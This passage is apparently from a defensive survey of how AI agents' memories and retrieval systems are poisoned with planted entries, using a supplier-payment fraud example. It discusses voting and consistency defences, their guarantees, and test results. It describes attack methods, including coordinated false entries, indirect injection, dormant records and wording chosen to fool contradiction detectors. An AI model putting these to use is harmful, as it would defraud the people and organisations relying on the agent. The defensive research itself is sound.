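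The claim that justifications rarely fail is the weakest part of Gärdenfors's case when the agent has an adversary. It may hold for an office on most days, but when someone takes over a mailbox, every later note from it loses its justification at once, and those are the notes that could lose the office money. A record of the channel each note came through would already help a great deal here, and it is much easier to keep than a full record of inferences.

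### Can an ordering replace records of origin?

Gärdenfors also argued that an entrenchment ordering already contains the reasons for an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. When the agent stops believing it is raining, the ordering will make it give up the belief about the hat too if rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, but keep that belief if he wears it in any weather. An observer could therefore learn from the ordering whether the rain was the agent's reason for its belief about the hat.

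del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, gave this idea mathematical support by proving that the two theories are equivalent. The equivalence concerns what they can express. As a consequence, del Val showed that David Poole's system of default reasoning and Yoav Shoham's logic of preferences can represent the same patterns of conclusions that an agent draws and may later withdraw. Two theories can be equivalent in this sense even if one is much cheaper to run or easier to keep up to date. Nor does the equivalence mean that a designer can find the right ordering without knowing the reasons.

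The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example about two people, Abe and Bob, that also applies to the supplier. Abe and Bob both believe that the mailbox is reliable and that the account ends in 77. Abe holds these as separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the mailbox is reliable and that the account ends in 77 if and only if the mailbox is reliable. Their belief sets are identical, but when both learn that the mailbox is unreliable, Abe still believes that the account ends in 77 and Bob concludes that it doesn't. AGM can reproduce this difference by giving the two men different orderings, so an ordering can record the effect of where a belief came from, but someone still has to know which ordering suits the agent.

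Recovering the reasons is harder. Gärdenfors considered a definition, due to Wolfgang Spohn, on which p is a reason for q if giving up p would also mean giving up q. Doyle objected that it fails when a belief has several independent reasons. In the office example, the invoice and the payment log both support 41. Giving up either one would not mean giving up 41, because the other would still support it, so by this definition neither is a reason for 41. The mailbox is the only support for 77, so it does count as a reason. A check that counted reasons this way would find one for 77, the fraudulent number, and none for 41, even though 41 has more support.

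Doyle also pointed out that no fixed ordering of claims can express majority voting. A memory that counts independent sources chooses between conflicting claims by how many sources support each side, so it can't replace its origin records with an ordering.

Even a correct ordering can become outdated. Suppose the office discovers that the payment software had merely copied the account number from the invoice. If the agent gives up the invoice, it should now give up 41 too. In AGM's terms, "the invoice is right or the account ends in 41" must fall to the same rank as "the invoice is right". The old ordering doesn't show that the first claim ranked higher because of the payment log. If the agent has kept origin records, the office can correct the log's entry and recompute the ordering.

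## Proofs: what can be guaranteed when the number of false entries is limited

Belief revision gave no way to choose between 41 and 77 without a ranking from outside its logic. A limit on how many entries the adversary can plant is also outside information, and several teams have proved what follows from such a limit. Their theorems mostly concern outvoting, where honest entries must outweigh planted ones.

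### Two offices with the same memory

The agents in two offices could hold the same five notes, word for word. In the first office, the supplier's account ends in 41, and a thief wrote the three notes about an account ending in 77. In the second, the supplier has moved to the account ending in 77, and a thief who owns an account ending in 41 wrote the other two notes.

An agent that decides only from the text must treat both offices alike, because its input is the same in both. If it answers 41, the second office pays a thief, and if it answers 77, the first one does. If it chooses at random, answering 41 with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first office and p in the second, so in at least one of them it is wrong with probability one half or more. The only safe answer is "41 or 77", but with that answer neither office can pay anyone.

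This exchange argument covers every rule that uses only the entries' content, including one that uses a much better language model. It requires both offices to be possible. A model that learned geography in training can reject a cluster of notes that name a false capital of France, but nothing in its training shows where this supplier banks.

The same obstacle arises in statistics. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a data set in which half the points are real and the other half follow the same distribution, shifted by a large amount, so no method can tell which half is real.

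*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) states a theorem about agent memory: any deterministic filter that reads only the entry and the question will let some harmful entry through. A filter that rejects everything is an exception to the theorem as stated. The exchange argument gives a version without this exception, in which a filter that accepts the supplier's genuine announcement must also accept the same words from a thief.

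Information that the adversary cannot forge would distinguish the two offices. An origin label can provide it, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) includes a machine-checked theorem about authority that depends on origin. A limit on the number of planted entries can also rule out one of the offices. Suppose the memory held four notes for 41 and three for 77, and the office knew that no thief could plant more than three. The four notes for 41 could not all be planted, so only the first office would be possible and the answer would be 41.

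If the adversary can plant at most t entries, any answer supported by more than t entries has support from at least one honest entry. If honest entries are always right, the agent can safely accept that answer. With t = 3 and the original five notes, neither number has enough support, and the agent should ask someone. If honest entries are sometimes mistaken, a safer rule is to require a lead of more than t entries. The winner then has more honest entries than any other answer, even if every planted entry supports it. If three notes support 77, the agent would need at least seven supporting 41 to accept it.

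A limit that is too low can lead the office to accept false entries. If the office wrongly believed a thief could plant only two notes, the three notes for 77 would pass the first test.

### Keeping the largest set without contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, built a filter whose guarantees rest on such a limit. They designed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents, often on the web, and gives them to a language model along with the question. An agent that consults its memory does much the same with entries. The filter works in four steps:

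1. The model answers the question from each document alone.
2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. A program builds a contradiction graph, with documents as points and a line between any two whose answers conflict. It then finds the largest set of points with no lines between them. If several sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
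4. The model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

Finding the largest set can take exponential time, but 20 documents have only about a million subsets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

For the supplier, every line in the graph joins an H note to a P note.

| Notes retrieved | Largest set without contradictions | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 honest, 3 planted | The three planted notes | 77 |
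| 4 honest, 3 planted | The four honest notes | 41 |
| 3 honest, 3 planted | A tie | The number in the top-ranked note |

The graph records only contradictions, so it doesn't help here for the planted notes to explain one another. They only need to agree on 77 and outnumber the honest notes.

Preferring higher-ranked documents makes sense for web search, where search engine companies have spent two decades making it hard to push a bad page to the top. An agent's memory, however, often ranks entries by similarity to the question. In Karunanidhi's test a planted entry always ranked first, so the tie-break would have favoured the adversary.

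When the detector never makes a mistake and the adversary controls fewer than half the documents, the filter keeps exactly the honest ones. The honest documents all agree, so they form a set without contradictions. Any contradiction-free set that includes a planted document must leave out every honest one, because the planted document contradicts them all. That set therefore contains only planted documents, so it is smaller than the honest set.

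Both assumptions about agreement can fail in an office. Suppose two of four honest notes are old and give the supplier's previous account, ending in 18, while the other two give the current one, ending in 41. Three planted notes that agree with each other would then form the largest consistent set, even though the honest notes outnumber them.

A planted note may also contradict nothing. Shen and colleagues reason that an attacker who wants a different answer must contradict the honest documents. But a thief could plant a note that gives the correct account and adds that this supplier's bank changes need no confirmation call. The model would answer 41 from that note when asked for the account number, so the filter would keep the note and pass its text to the model in the last step.

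### When the detector makes mistakes

Shen and colleagues also proved a result for an imperfect detector. Let k be the number of documents, of which the adversary controls at most one fifth, and let m be the number of honest ones. The detector wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest documents with probability at most ε₁. It misses one between an honest and a planted document with probability at most ε₂. The theorem requires

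ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < [(1 − μ)m − 1] / [(1 + δ)em]

where e is about 2.718, μ is a small constant below 1/2, and δ is one below 1. For large enough k, the probability that the largest set contains a planted document then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The filter can fail in two ways. False alarms may break up the honest set, although each one shrinks it by at most one document. A planted document may also join a large group of honest ones, but only if the detector misses its contradiction with every one of them. The proof shows that both failures become very unlikely, even if the planted documents never conflict with one another.

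The limit on false alarms is strict. With μ = 1/4, ε₁ must be below 1.6% for 20 documents, four of them planted, and below 0.3% for 100 documents, 20 of them planted. Adding documents therefore helps only if the detector also becomes more accurate. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests don't measure ε₁ and ε₂ directly, but they give little reason to expect so few false alarms.

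The method may still work outside the theorem's conditions. Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with 5% false alarms and either 20% or 40% missed contradictions. Planted documents hardly ever entered the largest set until they made up more than about 30% to 35% of all documents.

More seriously, both the proof and the simulations assume that the detector's errors are independent for each pair. If the detector misses 20% of contradictions independently, the chance that a planted note goes undetected against eight honest notes is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million. But if all eight notes give the account as 41, the detector's results for them will be nearly the same. An adversary would look for wording that hides the conflict with one of these notes, and that wording would probably hide the conflict with the others too, so the chance of going undetected could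 be close to 20%.

### Certificates for individual questions

An earlier defence, RobustRAG, can guarantee its answers to only some questions. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call its strategy "isolate-then-aggregate". The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer.

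To see how the certificate works, suppose the system answers a multiple-choice question using ten retrieved passages, each treated as its own group. The attacker can insert one passage, which pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one. If the vote among the other nine is six to three for the right answer, the attacker can only make it six to four. In general, the attacker cannot change the result if the winning answer's lead among the remaining honest passages exceeds the number of planted ones. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

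Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the frequent ones and asks the model to answer again from those alone. To certify a question, a program sorts the keywords in the honest answers into three groups:

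- Some are frequent enough to survive whatever the attacker does.
- Some are so rare that the planted answers can't save them.
- The rest survive only if the attacker repeats them.

The program runs the model on every possible combination of surviving keywords and records the worst result.

When one passage in ten was planted, Xiang and colleagues certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. Accuracy on the short-answer questions without an attack was 53–71%. When five passages in ten were planted, no question had a certificate. A question without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the program may be unable to rule out attacks that would fail.

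Computing the certificate requires knowing which passages are honest and what the right answer is, so an office can use it to test a defence in advance but can't run it on a live memory. For a live memory, the office could instead require a lead of more than t votes, as above, if it has good grounds for choosing t.

The threshold also determines how many planted notes it takes to get a false answer into the final prompt. In the short-answer tests, the default threshold never exceeded three answers, so three planted notes would always get "77" through. With only five notes, the threshold would be one, so both numbers would reach the model, which would have to choose between them without seeing the notes. A higher threshold keeps out larger clusters but discards more honest keywords.

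### Half of which entries?

"Fewer than half" refers to the entries that bear on the question, which may be a tiny part of the memory. Xiang and colleagues count honest passages with no useful information separately. If four of ten passages are planted, three are useful and three are irrelevant, the planted ones are a minority of the ten but outnumber the useful ones. If an office memory holds thousands of honest entries but only two about this supplier's account, three planted notes are enough for a majority of the entries about that account.

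Researchers who plant coordinated documents sometimes obtain that majority. In one test in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026), they had it in about 53% of cases, and RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG lowered the attack success rate only from 58% to 51%.

Newer methods still require a limit on the number of false entries. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare documents by how each one changes the internal state of a separate language model, and discard those far from the majority. They argue that a false claim leaves a trace in that state which an attacker can't erase by rewording. This can't be true of every false claim, since the same text produces the same internal state, whoever wrote it. Their theorem makes a narrower claim, because it assumes that fewer than half of the documents are planted and that planted documents affect the state in clearly different ways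 from honest ones. They acknowledge that not every false document will meet the second condition.

### Random samples from a live memory

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG start from a fixed collection of documents. Sharma points out that an agent keeps writing to its memory through the same channel the adversary uses, so the number of planted entries can grow as long as the adversary persists.

Sharma's own defence first rejects entries that lack a valid signature. For an adversary who can get entries signed, it relies on random samples. The system retrieves m candidate entries, draws k of them at random, answers from that sample, and repeats the process several times before taking a majority vote. If t of the candidates are planted, a sample contains none of them with probability

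C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. The bound assumes the worst, that a single planted entry in a sample always produces the attacker's answer.

ReliabilityRAG also has a sampling version for searches that return many documents. It draws higher-ranked documents more often, and its bound assumes that the final step gives a good answer whenever at least half the samples are clean. The table shows each formula's upper bound on the probability of failure. Sharma's figures are for five samples of five entries from 20 candidates. ReliabilityRAG's figures are for 20 samples of two documents from 50, with the weights from its experiments and the planted documents ranked highest.

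| Planted entries | Sharma's bound | ReliabilityRAG's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 40% | 38% |
| 3 | 68% | 97% |

These are upper limits, and actual failures may be rarer. With one planted entry among 20 candidates, Sharma found that the attack succeeded in 8% of 450 trials. But both systems guarantee almost nothing against a cluster the size of P1 to P3, though it makes up only 15% of the candidates in one and 6% of the documents in the other.

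Sharma's vote also depends on a judge, a language model that labels each sampled answer correct, malicious or neither. To label "77" malicious, the judge would already need the supplier's correct bank details. The office could avoid this requirement by grouping answers that give the same number.

### Forged identities

Counting sources instead of entries would stop one mailbox from counting as three votes, but the adversary may then try to look like several sources. Douceur studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), for networks that spread work over many computers in case some are hostile. In a Sybil attack, one entity, such as a person or a computer, presents many identities to others.

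Without a trusted authority, a computer can test whether two identities belong to different entities by giving them a task that one entity could not do alone, such as two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, one attacker can present any number of identities, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.
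- If q accepted identities can vouch for a new one, a group of attackers that controls q identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can collect enough vouchers for several identities. With 30 honest participants and three vouchers required, it can obtain ten.

An agent's memory is particularly exposed to the second limit because its entries arrive over weeks or months. Requiring some effort from each new sender, such as solving a puzzle, would slow an adversary down but wouldn't limit how many senders it could eventually imitate. The third limit applies to an agent that trusts new contacts because known contacts recommend them. Once the adversary controls enough recommenders, it can add as many other contacts as it wants.

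Douceur concluded that large systems can't realistically avoid these attacks without a central authority that certifies identities. Many systems rely on one implicitly. One storage network he describes identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A planned privacy feature for the addresses would have weakened the network's protection, even though the network's designers had changed nothing.

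Certification also takes a lot of work. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, someone must in practice check by hand or in person that each entity has only one identity, and the authority must find and cancel stolen identities. An office already does some of this when it approves suppliers. Its list can stop a thief from inventing ten suppliers, but not from taking over the mailbox of a real supplier already on the list.

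### When sources tell different agents different things

Some offices run several agents, each with its own memory. An adversary can then send them different messages, which makes the adversary harder to outvote. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, analysed this using generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

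Suppose the supplier's mailbox is the commander, and the lieutenants are two agents, one for payments and one for bookkeeping. The agents tell each other what they received. In the first case, the mailbox is uncompromised and sends 41 to both agents, but an attacker controls the bookkeeping agent, which reports that it received 77. In the second case, an attacker controls the mailbox and sends 41 to the payment agent and 77 to the bookkeeping agent, which correctly reports that it received 77.

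The payment agent sees the same messages in both cases. It has to accept 41 in the first, so it also accepts 41 in the second. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeping agent has to accept the 77 it received directly, so the two honest agents disagree. Lamport and colleagues extended this exchange argument to show that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal.

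With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant can solve the problem by taking the majority among the order he received and the orders that the other two report. The required share of loyal generals is higher than one half because a traitor can tell each listener something different. Agents that all read one shared memory don't face this difficulty.

Unforgeable signatures remove the threshold. The bookkeeping agent can no longer invent a message from the mailbox, and by comparing messages, the agents can catch a mailbox that signs both 41 and 77. But a signed message can still be false. Lamport and colleagues warn that their methods can only ensure that every processor uses the same input, which may still be meaningless. If a thief sends a signed 77 to both agents, both will agree on 77. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate devices, such as more than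 one radar in a missile defence system, so independent sources are still needed.

### When most of the data are false

Charikar and colleagues studied the case where only a fraction α of the data is honest and α may be well below one half. The exchange argument rules out a single reliable answer, but they showed that a method can often return a short list in which at least one answer is nearly right. They call this list-decodable learning.

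For notes about one fact, a simple count gives the same kind of result. Suppose the honest notes agree and make up at least a fraction α of the relevant notes. If the agent lists every answer supported by at least that fraction, the list must include the right answer and can't contain more than 1/α answers. With two honest notes out of five, α is 40% and the list has two answers, 41 and 77. If the thief plants 18 notes instead of three, α falls to 10%, and the list could grow to ten answers.

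Charikar and colleagues worked with measurements instead of single facts, for example to estimate an average when most of the measurements may be false. False data that closely resemble the honest data can't move the estimate far, while false data that differ sharply form a cluster of their own. The method gives each cluster its own estimate. For any ε up to 1/2, they proved that the list needs at most

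1 / [(1 − ε)α]

estimates. If 30% of the data are honest, this allows six estimates with ε = 0.5 and three with ε = 0.1. The shorter list has a larger possible error, by a factor of about 2.2, because the error bound grows with 1/√ε.

A small amount of verified data is then enough to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning and expect the number of verified points needed to choose among m candidates to be proportional to log m. In some problems, a single verified point suffices. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) similarly shows that a simple yes-or-no rule can be learned from paid online workers even when most of them are adversaries, provided the others make only limited random errors.

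An answer selected from a list using verified data can't be more accurate than the best answer on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier methods produced lists of low accuracy, so the answers selected from them were poor too.

The office could get the supplier's account number by calling a known phone number, and then it would not need a list. The list is more useful when the office can only check a proposed answer. Suppose its bank will confirm whether a given account belongs to the supplier. The agent can submit 41 and 77, and the bank will reject the thief's account however many notes support it. If the memory holds no honest note about the account, the right number may not be on the list. The bank will then reject every candidate, and the agent will pay neither the supplier nor the thief.

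## Experiments: defences that look for agreement among memories

A guarantee that assumes a limited number of planted entries is only as reliable as the office's estimate of that number. Several teams have built defences that need no such estimate. Most compare the entries an agent retrieves and drop those that disagree with the rest, while some newer designs drop entries that agree too closely. The evidence for these defences comes mainly from tests, and the results depend heavily on how many planted entries reach the agent at once.

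### One line of reasoning per memory

Some harmful entries look sensible until the agent applies them. A note that says to deal with urgent-looking emails first is reasonable advice for most mail, but it helps the thief when the urgent email is a fraud. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, therefore designed a defence that compares what the agent would do with each entry, instead of judging each text alone. It works in five steps:

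1. The agent retrieves several entries that bear on the question, four in most of the tests.
2. For each entry separately, the model explains how that entry leads to an answer. It then reduces the explanation to a chain of things and relations, such as "invoice → comes from → supplier → is paid into → account 41".
3. A language model acting as judge reads all the chains, writes a plan that reflects what most of them recommend, and decides whether each chain is consistent with that plan.
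4. The system drops the entries behind the inconsistent chains and saves those chains in a separate store of past errors, called lessons.
5. Before acting, the agent compares its own plan with the lessons and reconsiders if it finds a similar one.

In its general form, the third step gives each chain a divergence score and rejects those above a threshold. Wei and colleagues also tried computing the score from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On an agent that looks up hospital records, the best threshold still let 72% of attacks succeed. A clustering method cut this to 19%, but the agent then answered only 42% of ordinary questions correctly. Wei and colleagues chose the judge because it needed no threshold and better balanced blocking attacks with answering ordinary questions correctly.

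The main tests used GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. The adversary could write a few records directly into the memory, which is more access than the thief in the supplier example has. Without a defence, the planted records reached the hospital agent and the attack succeeded in every trial.

| Model and retrieval method | Success at the retrieval stage with A-MemGuard | Success end to end with A-MemGuard | Accuracy on ordinary questions, without and with A-MemGuard |
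|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 2% | 36% | 83%, 71% |
| Llama, DPR | 2% | 36% | 63%, 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 2% | 13% | 77%, 75% |
| Llama, REALM | 0% | 6% | 49%, 39% |

The ICML 2026 abstract of *A-MemGuard* reports that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure matches the results at the retrieval stage. End to end, the defence cut attack success by 64% to 94% on this agent, and by only 11% to 36% on an agent answering general-knowledge questions. The end-to-end figures matter more to an office, because it loses the same amount when it pays the thief, even if the defence caught the planted record at an earlier stage.

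Wei and colleagues also tested indirect injection, in which the adversary talks to the agent like any other user and gets it to store the harmful entries itself. Undefended agents became more vulnerable with each round, because they saved their corrupted answers and later used them as examples. A-MemGuard lowered the attack success rate from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 23.3% with Llama.

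Most of the protection came from comparing the chains. In one hospital configuration, removing both the comparison and the lessons raised the attack success rate from 36% to 71%, while removing only the lessons raised it to 41%. Retrieving more entries also lowered the rate, from 42% with two entries to 36% with four, 28% with six and 4% with eight.

That last result depends on Wei and colleagues' stated assumption that most of the memory is honest and only a small fraction is malicious. Under that assumption, extra entries mostly add honest votes. But the agent has only five relevant notes for the supplier's account. If it retrieves four, it gets either two honest and two planted notes or one honest and three planted, so honest notes are never in the majority.

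With three planted notes, the judge would probably conclude that the agent should pay into account 77. A-MemGuard would then drop the honest note and save "pay into 41" in its lesson store as a past error. The next time the agent considered paying into account 41, the correct one, that lesson would prompt it to reconsider.

Wei and colleagues gave a reason to expect honest memories to form a consensus. They turned records from 17 kinds of task into graphs of things and the relations between them, and found that honest and malicious records shared less than 1% of their links. But two honest records about different suppliers would also share few links. The measurement shows that malicious records differ from honest ones, but for a vote to work, the honest records must also agree with one another and outnumber the rest.

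Retrieving more entries also takes more computation. *MEMSAD* (2026), which presents a rival defence, points out that A-MemGuard has no formal bounds and repeats its comparison for every question, which takes more computation as the number of entries grows. On the hospital agent, A-MemGuard roughly doubled the text the model had to process, from about 3,600 to 7,800 tokens.

### Retests on newer models

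In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran A-MemGuard on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a comparison for their own method. On one set of hospital data, planted records got past the retrieval stage in 75% and 86% of trials, against about 2% in the original tests. The end-to-end rate was 65% with GPT-5.4-mini and 12% with Claude Haiku. A-MemGuard did much better on a second set of hospital data, where the rates were 12% and 4%.

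Indirect injection gave equally uneven results. On general-knowledge questions, the attack success rate with A-MemGuard was 69% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Claude Haiku. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these tests may understate what A-MemGuard can do. Still, an office could hardly use them to predict how well A-MemGuard would work on its own data. Protection also weakened as Liu and colleagues raised the number of planted records from 4 to 64. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) likewise reports that A-MemGuard works against small numbers of planted entries but fails once many consistent ones form the consensus.

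A different weakness appears when every entry is true. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that changes one step in memory formation at a time. They tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, counting only questions that the model answered correctly both with no memory and with a clean one.

| What the adversary influences | Attack success without a defence | With adapted A-MemGuard |
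|---|---|---|
| The text written to the memory | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| The evidence, part of it fabricated | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| The situations that true records come from | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| Which true records the memory keeps | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| The order in which the agent absorbs true records | 56.8% | 21.4% |

The average fell from 58.8% to 50.6%, almost entirely because of the last row. Pan and colleagues also let the agent form its memory from all the available records, instead of the subset chosen to mislead it. It then behaved correctly on 96% of questions, up from 29%. The misleading memory had not kept the records that would have corrected the agent, and a consistency check can't compare an entry with a record that isn't in memory. If the supplier had really changed banks and the office's memory held only invoices from before the change, every entry would agree on the old account.

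### Harm spread over several entries

A-MemGuard checks entries when the agent retrieves them. Checking them before storage would keep false entries out altogether, if each one already looked wrong when it arrived. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 cases and ten language models. In 353 cases, a single entry was plainly false. In 253, the harm came from several entries that were each plausible alone, and in 621, an entry did nothing until a particular situation arose.

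The basic write-time defence checked each new record for consistency before storing it. It was also tested in combination with a filter for unusual records and a method that reweights records at retrieval. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Kind of case | No defence | Consistency check | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
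| Several records together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| Dormant record | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

The consistency check almost eliminated the simplest attacks and lowered accuracy on clean tasks only from 94.4% to 93.7%. It more than halved the success rate of attacks that used several records, but more than a fifth of them still worked. Each record passes the check because it conflicts with nothing. For example, a note that the supplier has opened a second account does not contradict H1, and neither does a later note that the supplier would like to be paid there.

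Gao and colleagues then traced what happened to the records that write-time defences let in. In 39% of the cases with several records, the agent stored the records but failed to retrieve all of them together, so the harmful combination never formed. When it retrieved them together, they caused harm in 84% of cases. Some of the apparent protection therefore came from incomplete retrieval, and an agent that got better at retrieving related records would lose it.

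### Few in the memory, many among the retrieved

Suppose the office's memory holds 10,000 entries, of which only P1, P2 and P3 are false. They make up 0.03% of the memory. If the agent picked five entries at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry would be about 0.15%.

But retrieval tends to return entries on the subject of the question. If the agent retrieves the five notes about the supplier's account, three of them (60%) are planted, which is 2,000 times the planted notes' share of the whole memory. Most of the memory is still honest, as assumed, but this no longer protects the vote because most of the retrieved notes are planted.

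*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* measured this concentration using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The researchers planted three passages for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, then answered from the five highest-ranked passages. Over four runs, at least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%, making them a majority of the passages the model used.

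The team tested RobustRAG, which takes a vote, and ReliabilityRAG, which keeps the largest set of passages without contradictions. With short answers these are the same rule, so the two methods always agreed. The second column of the table gives their results. For the other two columns, the team ran a separate experiment that kept the question and the honest passages fixed and changed only the number of planted passages. This ruled out the explanation that questions attracting more planted passages were harder. CoordGuard is the team's own defence.

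| Planted passages among the five | Attack success with RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | No defence, fixed questions | CoordGuard, fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 51.9% | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 8.1% |

Voting works reasonably well against one planted passage but is nearly useless against three. Attack success rises most between one and two planted passages, even though two out of five is still a minority. Honest passages often give different answers or don't answer the question, so two planted passages that agree can be the largest group. The proofs for the two methods remain valid because they require enough useful honest passages, which these cases often lack.

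The 52.9% figure partly reflects how the team planted the passages. The team added them to a list of 50 candidates that a keyword search had already found, so they only had to place high enough in the final ranking. When the team put them in the full collection instead, where they had to pass the keyword search too, the share of cases with a planted majority dropped to 19.9%. But when at least one planted passage got through, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time without a defence and 41.7% with either voting method.

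Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones. In a single run with 20 passages instead of five, RobustRAG held the attack success rate to 20.5%, in line with what Wei and colleagues found when their agent retrieved eight entries. Retrieving more only helps if the collection has more honest passages on the question. An office agent that retrieved 20 entries would still find only two honest notes about the supplier's account, along with 15 about something else.

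### Removing groups that agree too closely

CoordGuard turns the usual test around and treats close agreement as a warning. Planted passages must resemble the question to be retrieved, and they tend to resemble one another because they support the same claim. CoordGuard looks for groups with both properties. It gives each pair of passages, i and j, a weight:

weight(i, j) = similarity(i, j) × the lower of relevance(i) and relevance(j)

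Similarity measures how close two passages are to each other, and relevance how close a passage is to the question, both computed from embeddings. Taking the lower relevance prevents one highly relevant passage from making up for an irrelevant partner. CoordGuard links pairs whose weight is unusually high for that question, and passages joined by links form a group. It then scores every group of two or more:

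score = average similarity × average relevance × log(1 + number of passages)

CoordGuard treats the group with the highest score as the suspect. It can remove that group every time, or only when the score exceeds a threshold set using honest passages. The version with a threshold used a different embedding model, and 20% of honest question sets would exceed its threshold. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly when nobody has planted anything.

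| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success when a planted passage gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removing a group | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard with a threshold | 31.5% | 33.1% |

Always removing the group cuts attack success by about 70%, but the model also loses two fifths of its correct answers. Genuine passages about the same fact also resemble one another, and CoordGuard removed a group for about 90% of the questions that nobody had attacked. In 80% of the cases where this reduced accuracy, the answer had come from a single source and CoordGuard had removed the only evidence for it. Much of what an office knows probably also comes from single sources. For example, a supplier's bank details may appear only in its invoices.

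The loss of accuracy varies with the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, attack success fell from 73.5% to 30.9%, while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

Deleting half the passages might have weakened the attack no matter which ones were chosen, so the team compared CoordGuard with other ways of removing the same number. On questions where CoordGuard found a group, the attack succeeded 47% of the time after random removal and 14% of the time after CoordGuard's removal. Choosing a group by size alone worked about as well as using the full score, so finding related passages matters much more than the exact formula.

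Recognising an attack from the score is harder. Across seven embedding models, a randomly chosen attacked question scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team concedes that the method "audits coordination, not truth", so it would treat three genuine emails about a change of bank the same way as P1 to P3.

Removing the planted passages also doesn't supply the right answer. After CoordGuard's removal, the model correctly answered 21% of the questions on which the attack had originally succeeded, still gave the attacker's answer to 12%, and gave some other wrong answer to 61%. When the team replaced the removed passages with others known to be honest, the model answered 40% correctly. An agent that pays suppliers should therefore stop and ask when CoordGuard removes a group, because guessing an account number that is neither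 the supplier's nor the attacker's could also lose the money.

### Clusters of text and clusters of writers

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar defence. The system retrieves ten passages instead of five, discards near-copies, and clusters the rest by meaning. It then removes the most suspicious cluster, judged by relevance, size and tightness, but only if that cluster has at least three members. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o when five of the ten passages were planted.

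| Question set | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30% | 33% | 46% | 8% |
| Natural Questions | 40% | 30% | 37% | 0% |
| MS MARCO | 23% | 37% | 40% | 2% |

On two of the three question sets, both voting defences did worse than no defence. A capable model that reads all the passages together can sometimes tell that something is wrong, perhaps because it already knows the answer, and voting gives it less chance to use that judgement.

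GuardRAG kept more accuracy than CoordGuard, but the two teams used different models and attacks, so their results don't show which defence is better. GuardRAG has the same basic problem with honest agreement. When Jiao and colleagues added honest passages that said the same thing in different words, accuracy without an attack fell from 90% to 72%. Near-identical copies didn't cause this drop, because GuardRAG had already discarded the extras. The minimum cluster size protects small groups of honest passages, but GuardRAG would also keep P1 and P2 if the thief wrote only those two notes.

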